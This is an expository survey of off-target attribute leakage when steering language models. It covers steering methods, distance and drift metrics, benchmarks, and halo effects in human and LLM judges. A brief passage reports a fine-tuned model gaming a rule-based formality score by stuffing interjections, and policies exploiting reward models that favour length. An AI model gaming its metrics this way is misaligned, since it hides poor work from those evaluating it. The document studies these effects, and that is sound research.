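# Off-target attribute leakage when steering one preference dimension of a language model

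## What it means for steering one attribute to change another

Off-target attribute leakage is a change in one property of a language model's answers that results from trying to change another. For example, a user who finds an assistant's answers thin might ask for more helpful ones. The new answers are more helpful but also longer, although the user never mentioned length. Papers also call this a side effect, entanglement or cross-objective interference.

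In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled version of this case. They gave three chat models (GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B) the opening messages of 200 conversations, both with a neutral system prompt and with the added sentence "Please be helpful in your response." Qwen3-8B then judged which of the two answers was more detailed. It picked the "helpful" answer 62.9% of the time, compared with about half the time expected if the instruction had no effect on detail. Some other instructions had stronger effects. Answers written under the "concise" instruction were judged more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons. The judge could not declare a tie and was itself one of the three models, so these percentages are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

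### Attributes, rewards and weights

An attribute is one property of a response that somebody can score. For the dataset HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected scores from about 200 human annotators on some 37,000 responses. Each response has five scores, all from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall and how well it matches what the user wanted.
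- Correctness covers truth and completeness together: no errors, and nothing missing that the prompt asked for.
- Coherence is clarity and self-consistency.
- Complexity runs from language a child can follow to the professional vocabulary of a lawyer or engineer.
- Verbosity runs from the tersest possible answer to a long-winded or richly detailed one, relative to what the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while "yes" plus a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore have different verbosity scores.

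One example in the annotators' guide asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage on blue light and eye damage. A response that only copies the passage's opening sentence scores 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. A proper summary scores 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Steering is any method meant to change a chosen score in such a list, called the target attribute. In this example, the more helpful response is also wordier and more complex.

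Human scoring is slow, so developers train a reward model on human or machine judgments to predict the score of a new response. It may output a single score or one per attribute. The model that writes the responses is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Training the policy against a reward model shifts that distribution toward responses with high scores.

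With several scores per response, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The usual device is a weighted sum:

R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + vₖrₖ

Here r₁ to rₖ are the rewards for the k attributes, and v₁ to vₖ are the preference weights. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to helpfulness and verbosity, with both rewards on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 64 and 40. With weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, the long answer has the higher total, 70 to 64, but with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 the short one does, 27.2 to 20.

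Giving verbosity a weight of zero removes it from the total reward but does not hold it constant. Because the helpfulness and verbosity rewards correlate positively, Wang, Lin and colleagues expect a policy that maximizes helpfulness alone to become wordier too. They therefore saw no need to train with a positive weight on verbosity.

### Ways to steer

The simplest method is a prompt, such as "be concise" or "be friendly". It needs no training, but it has no numerical setting for the strength of the effect.

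Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning lets users request particular attribute scores from a model. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) label each training response with its attribute scores, written as text (quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9), and train a model to produce the response from the prompt and the label. At inference, the user writes the label. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training does not explicitly enforce a match between the response and the requested scores.

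Weight conditioning conditions the model on preference weights instead of scores. Directional Preference Alignment, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, puts these weights in the system prompt. During training, the model samples several responses for each combination of prompt and weights, and learns from the one whose attribute scores have the highest weighted sum.

Merging starts from several models, each trained on a single reward. The operator averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. A new preference needs only a new average, but the operator has to store all the models.

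Steering adds a vector to a language model's activations while the model runs. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text, and a steering vector is a direction among those numbers associated with an attribute. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) write the intervention as h′ = h + αn̄v, where h is the original activation, v the direction, α the strength and n̄ a scaling factor for the layer. They find v by contrasting the average activations on prompts that express a behavior with those on prompts that suppress it.

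### What counts as leakage

For any of these methods, leakage in an attribute that the request did not ask to change is the difference between two averages: the attribute's mean score in the steered model's responses, minus its mean score in the unsteered model's responses to the same prompts. If s is the score of that attribute,

leakage = mean of s(steered responses) − mean of s(unsteered responses)

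The prompts have to be the same because questions differ in how much length, expertise or caution they call for. When the task is to rewrite a text the user supplies, that text can serve as the baseline instead.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, subtract in the order given here. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, arrange every score so that higher is better and then subtract in the opposite order, so a positive difference means harm. A small difference can also be misleading if the steering hardly changed its target. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), a study of persona prompts, corrects for this by dividing the change in each other trait by the change in the target trait.

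Leakage in this sense is a measured effect and does not imply a fault. The "helpful" prompt of Cho and colleagues also made answers seem more efficient in 59.0% of comparisons, and few users would complain about that. Whether a leak is a fault depends on its cause, and at least four different situations produce similar numbers.

### Four cases that look alike

**A spurious correlation.** A model may have learned from its training data that two attributes usually go together. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts. When the request was to make a text harder to read, with no word about formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Nothing in the two scores requires this. The reading-difficulty score depends on sentence length and syllables per word, the formality score on the mix of parts of speech,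 and a writer can change one while leaving the other alone. The model also did worse when a request ran against the usual pattern. For rewrites that should be harder to read and less formal, or the reverse, the median distance between request and result was 0.535, against 0.404 when both attributes were to move the same way. (Each attribute runs from 0 to 1.)

Chang and colleagues drew four rewrites from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, kept whichever came closest to the request, and got a lower median error than single rewrites from any model they tested. This suggests that the error came more from how the models usually write than from a limit on what they can write. However, the comparison covers four attributes at once, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of reading difficulty and formality in particular.

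Some attributes change together because the task links them. Explaining how to contest a tax assessment takes more words than a yes or no, so the extra length isn't an error when a user asks for a fuller explanation. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also be linked, but in opposite directions. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dangerous question, which an assistant that is as helpful as possible would answer and a harmless one would decline.

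It is often hard to tell a real dependence between attributes from a learned association. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3 to be both expert and concise, its answers beat the neutral ones on conciseness only 48% of the time, down from 81% when they asked for conciseness alone. They suggest that sounding expert requires a minimum length. That may be true, but the result could be the same if either the model or the judge had merely learned to associate expertise with long answers. Cho and colleagues themselves note that a concise answer can come across as expert.

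One way to interpret a change in an off-target attribute is to compare it with an outside standard for how much the two attributes should move together. Personality traits have such a standard because they are correlated in people too. *The Illusion of Debiasing* compares the movement of traits in models with the corresponding slopes in a sample of 25,914 people. If a model matched those slopes, its leakage would resemble the way traits vary together in people. Nobody has a comparable standard for most attributes of chatbot answers.

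A user may request a combination of attribute scores that no response can have. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a request to summarize "Romeo and Juliet" with helpfulness at 10 and verbosity at 1. A helpful summary that short is difficult or impossible to write, and a model conditioned on those scores, as in SteerLM, may respond in an uncontrolled way. Preference weights avoid this problem because one of the available responses always has the highest weighted sum. However, weights only express a trade-off between attributes, so the user can no longer specify a level of verbosity and has to accept whatever amount the trade-off yields.

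Whether a combination counts as unattainable depends on the data and on how each attribute is defined. The same paper's formal definition counts a combination as infeasible when it is absent from the data for that prompt, but it may be absent only because it is rare. If verbosity means word count, a full summary of a five-act play cannot score near the bottom. On the HelpSteer scale, a verbosity of 0 means that the response is as concise as possible and adds nothing beyond what the prompt requested, so a tight summary of several sentences might qualify. Chang and colleagues assume that their requests are attainable, so some of the error they measure could come from requests that no rewrite would have satisfied.

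Steering too strongly can reduce the overall quality of the text. A response that breaks down into repetition will score lower on expertise, warmth and correctness, but we learn little from this about how those attributes relate to one another. Goyal and Daumé distinguish general specificity, which means that fluency and unrelated abilities are preserved, from control specificity, which means that closely related properties are preserved. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer innocent requests should still refuse harmful ones. Yang and colleagues also scored language quality, task ability and safety separately when they tested 23 methods, and found that side effects generally grew as steering became stronger.

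Some leakage occurs even when steering doesn't break the text. Ong and colleagues first measured how strongly they could apply each steering vector without causing degenerate output, and stayed within that range. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors they tested still moved together. The median shift among those pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas vectors in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

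Of the four, a spurious correlation is the clearest fault, because a response with only the requested change exists and the model fails to produce it. Damaged text is also a fault, but the first remedy is weaker steering. When the attributes really depend on each other or the request is unattainable, a system can at most make a sensible compromise and perhaps tell the user about it. More than one of these can occur in the same case. When steering toward "more helpful" leads to longer answers, some of the extra length may be information the user needed and some may be padding that past raters happened to reward.

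### What a request leaves open

Calling a leak a fault also assumes we know what the user wanted for the attributes they did not mention, and usually we do not. Someone who asks for more helpful answers may want them to stay the same length, may welcome extra detail, or may not care about length.

Researchers disagree about what a request implies for the attributes it doesn't mention. Chang and colleagues assume that every unmentioned attribute should stay at its value in the source text, so any movement counts as error. Guo and colleagues let users fix the level of some attributes and train the model to maximize the rest, so a request about helpfulness alone is also a request for as much honesty and harmlessness as possible. If a user asked only for helpfulness and the response also became more honest, the change would be an error under Chang and colleagues' convention but a success under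 Guo and colleagues'. When attributes are combined in a weighted sum, a zero weight expresses indifference to an attribute. SteerLM's label has a slot for every attribute, and in their main evaluation Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else, including humor and creativity, to 0.

Users can remove some of this ambiguity by being explicit. Chang and colleagues tested prompts that told the model not to change anything else, but with Llama 3.1 8B, much of the movement in the rewrites was still in directions nobody had requested.

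## How leakage is measured

Because Chang and colleagues count any movement in an unmentioned attribute as error, they can calculate side effects as distances. They describe a text by its attribute scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat the list of scores as a point in a "goal space" with one dimension per attribute. A request to rewrite a text then involves three points:

- z₀, the source text.
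- z*, the target, which has the scores the user wants. For attributes the request does not mention, the target keeps the source's score.
- z, the rewrite the model produces.

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the target and the rewrite:

steering error = ‖z* − z‖

A model can err by moving the wrong distance in the requested direction or by moving in some other direction. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues draw a line from z₀ through z* and split the error into parts parallel and perpendicular to that line.

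miscalibration = (length of the part of z* − z along the line) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (length of the part of z* − z at right angles to the line) / ‖z − z₀‖

Miscalibration is divided by the movement the user requested, while orthogonality is divided by the movement that took place. The best value for both is zero.

Take two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and a source text that scores 0.4 on each. The user wants the text harder to read, at 0.7, and does not mention formality, so z₀ = (0.4, 0.4) and z* = (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a rewrite at z = (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.2 too formal:

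steering error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

orthogonality = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71

The model covered two-thirds of the requested distance and moved formality exactly as far as it moved difficulty.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, here 45 degrees. It does not depend on the size of the movement. A rewrite at (0.40, 0.42) has an orthogonality of 1, the worst possible, although formality has barely changed, while a rewrite at (0.7, 0.6) has an orthogonality of only 0.55 with ten times as much leakage into formality. The sine is also zero for a rewrite that moves in the opposite direction to the one requested, making the text easier to read and leaving formality unchanged. Miscalibration detects this error, but it does not distinguish overshooting from undershooting, since 0.6 and 0.8 are equally far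 from 0.7.

When a request names several attributes, orthogonality can be high without any leakage in the sense used here. Suppose a user asks for difficulty and formality to rise by 0.3 each, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 and formality by 0.1. Orthogonality is then 0.51, even though the only attributes that changed were the two the user asked to change.

### The text-rewriting test

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to four attributes that a program can score by rule. With a learned judge, an apparent steering error might instead be the judge's error.

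- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level: 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. It takes the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before repetition pushes the ratio of distinct words to all words below a threshold, usually 0.72.
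- Length is the word count.

The scale from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel passages and television synopses. Reading difficulty runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9 and length from 78 to 1,509 words, so a step of 0.1 is about one school grade or 143 words. Values beyond either end count as 0 or 1, so a text that grows from 1,600 to 2,000 words shows no change in length.

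The test paired 64 source texts with 32 targets each, for a total of 2,048 goals. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. A template turned the numbers into words, with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. Since words like "slightly" don't specify an exact amount, Chang and colleagues also sorted the scores into the same coarse bins before computing the metrics.

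They spread the goals evenly over goal space rather than drawing them from chat logs, where users often ask for a text to be more formal and longer but rarely more formal and shorter. A model that lengthens whatever it makes formal would do well on goals sampled from the logs, and the leakage would go undetected. They also sampled source texts evenly, but results were similar without this correction.

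Chang and colleagues published the test in March 2026, but the models in it are older, with versions dating from January 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to April 2025 (GPT-4.1). GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error for a single rewrite, 0.429, compared with 0.770 for picking random levels for each attribute. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which means that its typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Movement in a random direction through four dimensions would have a median of about 0.91, so the model was following its instructions, but loosely. The figure of 0.718 overstates leakage into unrequested attributes. Each request left only one attribute unmentioned, so part of the sideways movement must come from changing the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions.

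Larger models were better at judging how much to change the text. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, while orthogonality hardly changed. Models in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families also did worse on requests for unusual combinations of attributes, such as text that is harder to read but less formal.

Models may leak attributes because they carry over correlations already present in the source texts. Chang and colleagues checked this on a small scale for Llama 3.1 8B. They predicted each output score from the source and the instruction, then measured how the prediction errors correlated across attributes. For many pairs of attributes that correlate positively in the sources, the errors correlated negatively. At least some of the coupling therefore seems to come from the model.

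#### Prompt wording and repeated sampling

Much of the off-target movement remained even when the prompt warned the model to change nothing else. The standard test prompt included this warning, to be followed even if the result sounded unnatural. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chang and colleagues compared this prompt with others that lacked the warning, suggested specific edits, or asked the model to plan its edits first. Dropping the warning and adding specific suggestions cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The warning lowered orthogonality somewhat, but it also seems to have made the requested changes smaller.

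Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. In the four-attempt comparison described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and a median orthogonality of 0.673. The gains slowed after that, with each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowering the median error by at most 0.031. These gains overstate what a user would get, because Chang and colleagues chose the best rewrite with the same formula they used to grade it, and a user who types "slightly more formal" has no numerical target to select by.

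### Unrequested changes in newer models

Tests of 2026 models use other tasks and other measures, so nobody can set their numbers beside 0.718. They do suggest that an instruction to preserve the original can work well when it fits the task. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Because they had made the bugs, they knew the smallest possible repair, and could define

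excess edit = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the broken code, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair. The distance d is the number of code tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For one bug that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the short one.

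Across 50 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the mean excess was 0.195. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the mean fell to 0.131, so about two-thirds of the excess remained. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The clause worked much better than the warning in the rewriting test, likely in part because a small repair and a correct repair are the same thing here, so asking for one also helps the model reach the target. A request to make a text much longer and much more formal forces the model to change nearly every sentence while holding the remaining attribute steady.

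*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) studied essays that GPT-5-mini revised in response to expert feedback. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the model shifted the essays' meaning further than human revisers did, and largely in one common direction. The study measured these shifts as changes in sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, so it shows that something changed but doesn't identify which attribute.

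Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that each would hold up under peer review. They then measured a single attribute by counting sentences that restricted or questioned a claim without support in the material the model had. In paragraphs analyzing results, the human originals and GPT-4o's revisions both had 0.04 such sentences per 100 words, while the newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-astra had 0.47 and 1.30. Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.08.

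The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the revisions from every model, including GPT-6-astra, stayed about as cautious as the originals. It is therefore debatable whether the added caution counts as leakage, because a request to survive peer review can be read as a request for caution. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's revisions against the full papers and found that most of the claims it withdrew outright had been overstated, but most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

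### Summarizing many side effects in one number

Researchers who compare steering methods often measure a dozen or more off-target attributes and then combine them. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for methods that change activations, use the root-mean-square drift. If y is the unsteered score on a dataset and y′ the steered score, then over the n datasets outside the target

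entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² ]

Effectiveness on the target attribute is measured differently, as the average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y). This is the share of the gap between the original score y and the maximum of 1 that steering closed. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as 0.125.

SteerScope, the evaluation suite of Yang and colleagues, keeps the sign, with harm counted as positive, and divides the change in each of its eleven side-effect metrics by that metric's range:

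degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the metric

The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven degradations. A value of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of ten percent of their range. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses a third option, the average absolute change, which ignores signs but, unlike squaring, does not give extra weight to large changes.

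These formulas can rank the same methods differently. Consider three invented methods and four off-target scores, each from 0 to 1 with higher better:

| Method | Changes in the four scores | Root-mean-square drift | Average absolute change | Average degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

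A and B have the same root-mean-square drift, although A improves every attribute and B badly damages one. C looks harmless by average degradation because its gains cancel its losses. This can easily happen in practice. The eleven metrics in SteerScope include the success rate of jailbreak prompts and the rate at which the model refuses innocent requests. If steering makes a model refuse more of everything, so that the first rate falls by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.2, the two changes cancel in the composite. SteerScope also takes the absolute value of its social-bias scores, so they do not change when a bias reverses direction but stays equally strong.

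None of the three side-effect averages shows where a score started. If the share of harmful requests that a model answers rises from 1% to 6%, the drift is 0.05, the same as for a rise from 50% to 55%, but in the first case the model answers six times as many harmful requests as before. Siu and colleagues also considered dividing drift by the remaining room for improvement, but decided against it. A one-point change on a dataset where the model already scores 99% would then count as much as a change from 0% to 100% elsewhere. That is a good reason not to rescale drift, but readers therefore need the baseline scores as well.

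Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, combine target and side effects in a single difference:

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

The target effect is the probability that a judge finds more emphasis on the target value in the steered response than in the unsteered one. Spillover is the same probability averaged over the other values, and the net effect is the target effect minus spillover. In Pan and colleagues' test on climate questions, a correction to the steering vectors raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. Most of the gain came from spillover, which fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the target effect rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. If 50% means no change, spillover was 0.6 points below that level without the correction and 7.1 points below it with the correction. Pan and colleagues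 regard spillover at or below 50% as ideal, so the drop counts as an improvement in their formula, but it is more leakage for a user who wanted the other values left as they were.

#### The full table

Leakage can also be reported in a table instead of a summary, with one row for each steered attribute and one column for each measured attribute. Cell (i, j) holds the signed change in the mean score on attribute j when steering toward i, and an extra row gives the unsteered scores. The diagonal cells, where i = j, are the target effects, and the other changes are leakage. The table preserves the sign of each change, the baseline and the identity of the attribute. It also has two cells for each pair of attributes because leakage can differ between the two directions. For example, asking for concise answers may make them seem less expert even if asking for expert answers has little effect on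 their length.

Siu and colleagues publish breakdowns of this kind for each model and method, with the unsteered scores at the top and markers of statistical significance. Yang and colleagues also report each metric separately and find that the ranking of methods changes from metric to metric, which an average would have hidden. However, a full table requires more care with chance results. Five targets and 18 datasets make 90 cells for each model and method, and at the usual 5% level, four or five of them would look significant even if steering did nothing.

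#### When two attributes are steered together

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user asks for two things at once, which a table built from single requests cannot show. The researchers asked models for five levels of humor while keeping the requested level of persuasiveness fixed. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting texts in pairs and ranked them by humor. The score is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the intended order, where 1 means that the two match exactly.

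In a story-writing task, the correlation for Llama 3.2 11B was 0.81 when humor was the only request and 0.36 when persuasiveness was specified too. For Qwen3 14B it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the interference differed greatly between the two models. Because the measure uses ranks, it misses effects that don't change the order of the texts. If a request for persuasiveness made all five texts half as funny, the correlation would stay the same. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) measures the distance between the highest and lowest average score that one trait can reach while a second trait is held at one of its extremes. That distance would shrink if all the texts became half as funny.

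### Copies and weak steering

If a model returns the source text unchanged, its movement at right angles to the request is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and Chang and colleagues' convention assigns a perfect orthogonality of 0. In a simpler version of the test, with two attributes and one requested change, Llama 3.1 8B copied the source for 135 of 1,024 prompts. Its mean orthogonality was low, at 0.147, but its mean miscalibration was 0.986, nearly the value of 1 that a copy receives. When Chang and colleagues trained the model to minimize orthogonality alone, orthogonality fell to 0.025 and miscalibration rose to 1.463.

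The two numbers therefore have to appear together. Zhu and colleagues guard against the same problem by computing edit size only for repairs that pass the tests, so a model gets no credit for returning the broken code unchanged. But each model's average then covers a different set of tasks, and a weak model's average may come from a few easy bugs.

A text unrelated to the source could also score well if it had exactly the requested length and formality. Chang and colleagues used a language model to flag rewrites that no longer matched their source, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They removed at most six responses from any run of the test.

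Side effects usually grow with steering strength, so a method can look selective only because it was applied weakly. In *Steering Without Breaking*, steering sentiment with more internal features raised the model's sentiment scores but also interfered more with topic and style. For each method, Siu and colleagues discard the settings that disturb ordinary responses too much, then choose those with the best target performance from the rest. This leaves the methods with unequal effects on the target, so a method with lower entanglement may be more selective or may just steer more weakly.

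*The Illusion of Debiasing* divides side effects by the target effect, which partly solves the problem. Suppose one method improves its target by 0.6 with a drift of 0.10, and another by 0.2 with a drift of 0.05. The first has the lower ratio, 0.17 against 0.25. But the ratio is a fair comparison only if drift grows in proportion to the target effect. If the first method already has a drift of 0.06 when its target effect is 0.2, the second is better when only a small change is needed. The ratio is also unstable when the target effect is close to zero. Yang and colleagues avoid both problems by running each adjustable method at many strengths and plotting side effects against target effect, so readers can compare methods at the same target effect.

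Such a curve must also measure the right off-target attributes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists three things an evaluation of steering must measure: the target response over a range of strengths, the effects on behaviors meant to stay fixed, and the loss of general capability. The effects on other behaviors are easy to omit. Yang and colleagues note that AxBench, an earlier benchmark, checks only fluency and instruction following for side effects, and neither check would detect that a model had become more formal or more flattering.

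Some of the change may also be unrelated to the concept the steering vector is supposed to represent, because any push on a model's activations can disturb its output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore compares steering vectors with three kinds of control. The first has the same length as the real vector, the second comes from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the third is matched on how far it shifts the model's output probabilities on off-target text. If a control produces the same side effects as the real vector, the concept did not cause them.

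### Who does the scoring

Few attributes can be measured as directly as length can by word count, so most studies use a language model as a judge. The judge's scores for one attribute may be influenced by another, which psychologists call a halo effect. This is a particular problem when measuring leakage because the bias can be mistaken for leakage. Suppose steering raises warmth by 1 point without changing accuracy, but the judge adds 0.3 points to the accuracy score for each point of warmth. The study will report 0.3 points of leakage that did not occur.

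Several comparisons with human raters suggest that language models conflate attributes when they score text. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects of a summary correlated with each other much more strongly than human scores did. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, the correlation between scores for simplicity and preservation of meaning was above 0.8 for language models and 0.25 for human raters.

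A high correlation does not prove a halo, since good texts tend to be good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tried to remove this genuine correlation and measure what was left. On one set of essays, the median for the language models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On a second set it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model had a higher value than the more halo-prone human. The result depended heavily on the statistical calibration, and the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when calibrated on their own. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable, and human ratings are an imperfect standard because they can contain halo too.

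The usual precaution is to ask the judge about one attribute at a time. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does the same for its main results. This prevents one score from influencing the next within a single answer, but it cannot help if the judge already counts length as part of expertise.

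A more direct check is to give the judge texts that differ in only one attribute and see whether its scores for the other attributes change. Liao and colleagues did something close to this by planting sentences of known type. Their judge flagged 97% of the planted unsupported qualifications, and only 6% of the planted claims and legitimate limitations. Rule-based scores, where they exist, can also be used to check the judge. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare original texts with their rewrites on all four attributes in a single prompt. It agreed with the rule-based scores 84.1% of the time on length, 73.3% on formality, 73.2% on reading difficulty and 67.0% on lexical diversity. The judge could detect the changes, but errors of that size could easily hide a leak of a few percentage points.

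Evaluation becomes circular when the judge is also the reward model used to train the policy. Training favors responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly. If it gives longer answers higher helpfulness scores even when they are no more helpful, the trained policy will write longer answers, and the evaluation will show a gain in helpfulness. Testing the reward model beforehand on a fixed set of responses (an audit distribution) offers limited protection, because the trained policy may write responses unlike any in that set.

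Even an exact rule can be exploited in this way. After Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce steering error as they had defined it, the model made one news text less formal partly by raising the share of interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%. The formality score fell by 17.3 points, as requested, but the added filler lengthened the sentences and raised reading difficulty by 2.7 grades. The rules detected the rise in reading difficulty but could not measure whether a reader would accept the result as an informal news story. Measuring that would require a judge that was not used in training.

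## How correlated reward dimensions move together

When two rewards tend to rise and fall together across a model's responses, training the model on one usually changes the other. The size of the change depends on the covariance between the two rewards, which a developer can estimate by sampling responses and scoring them. Correlations between human labels are easier to find but are only a rough guide to that covariance.

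### Correlations in the human labels

HelpSteer2 has the same five attributes as HelpSteer, with new prompts, responses and annotators. The correlations with helpfulness in the two datasets are as follows (1 means that two scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 that they have no linear relation):

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
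| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In the first dataset, correctness and helpfulness scores are very strongly correlated (0.8525). Wang and colleagues predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes with a linear regression, which explained 73.0% of its variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525 squared), so the other three attributes add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence's correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness therefore seems to arise mostly because coherent responses are usually also correct.

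Other attributes have weaker or negative correlations with overall quality. In Open Assistant, a dataset with volunteers' ratings, Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humor.

### Why the labels correlate

Some of the correlation comes from the attributes themselves, since an answer full of errors is rarely useful. Their definitions also overlap. Correctness includes completeness, so an accurate answer to the wrong question would score low on both correctness and helpfulness.

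Raters are another source of correlation between reward dimensions. In 1920, Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences ratings of that person's separate qualities. Although a correlation alone cannot prove a halo effect, an experiment can do so by changing something that should affect only one rating and checking whether the others shift. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests language models this way, using prompts that describe one attribute of an item as good or bad and measuring whether the model's rating of an unrelated attribute shifts.

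*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports evidence that people's judgement of one attribute can affect their judgement of others. Crowdworkers marked errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some of the outputs were distractors, written by the same model for a different prompt. Distractors should be less relevant, but they should contain no more factual errors or self-contradictions than other outputs. The crowdworkers still marked them down for both, although the instructions told them to judge factuality in absolute terms. They did not mark distractors down for repetition, refusals or formatting, so the halo effect applied to only some attributes.

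Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or authoritatively, and carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, while the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Separate groups gave the two ratings, so a rater's score for one could not have influenced their score for the other. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the assertive answers were better or only seemed better.

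Language models conflate attributes too, especially when they give several scores at once. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 scored news summaries on four attributes in a single output. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency with the article had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used factor analysis on 12,000 GPT-4o judgments and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on one factor. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each attribute of an essay in a new call reduced the median correlation between attributes, after adjusting for essay quality, from 0.31 to 0.16.

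Correlations also depend on which models wrote the responses. A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the responses in HelpSteer. Those in HelpSteer2 came from three generations of Nvidia's models, from Mixtral and from people. Nearly all of the HelpSteer2 responses are coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. An attribute that hardly varies cannot explain much of the difference between helpful and unhelpful responses, which is probably why coherence is less correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer.

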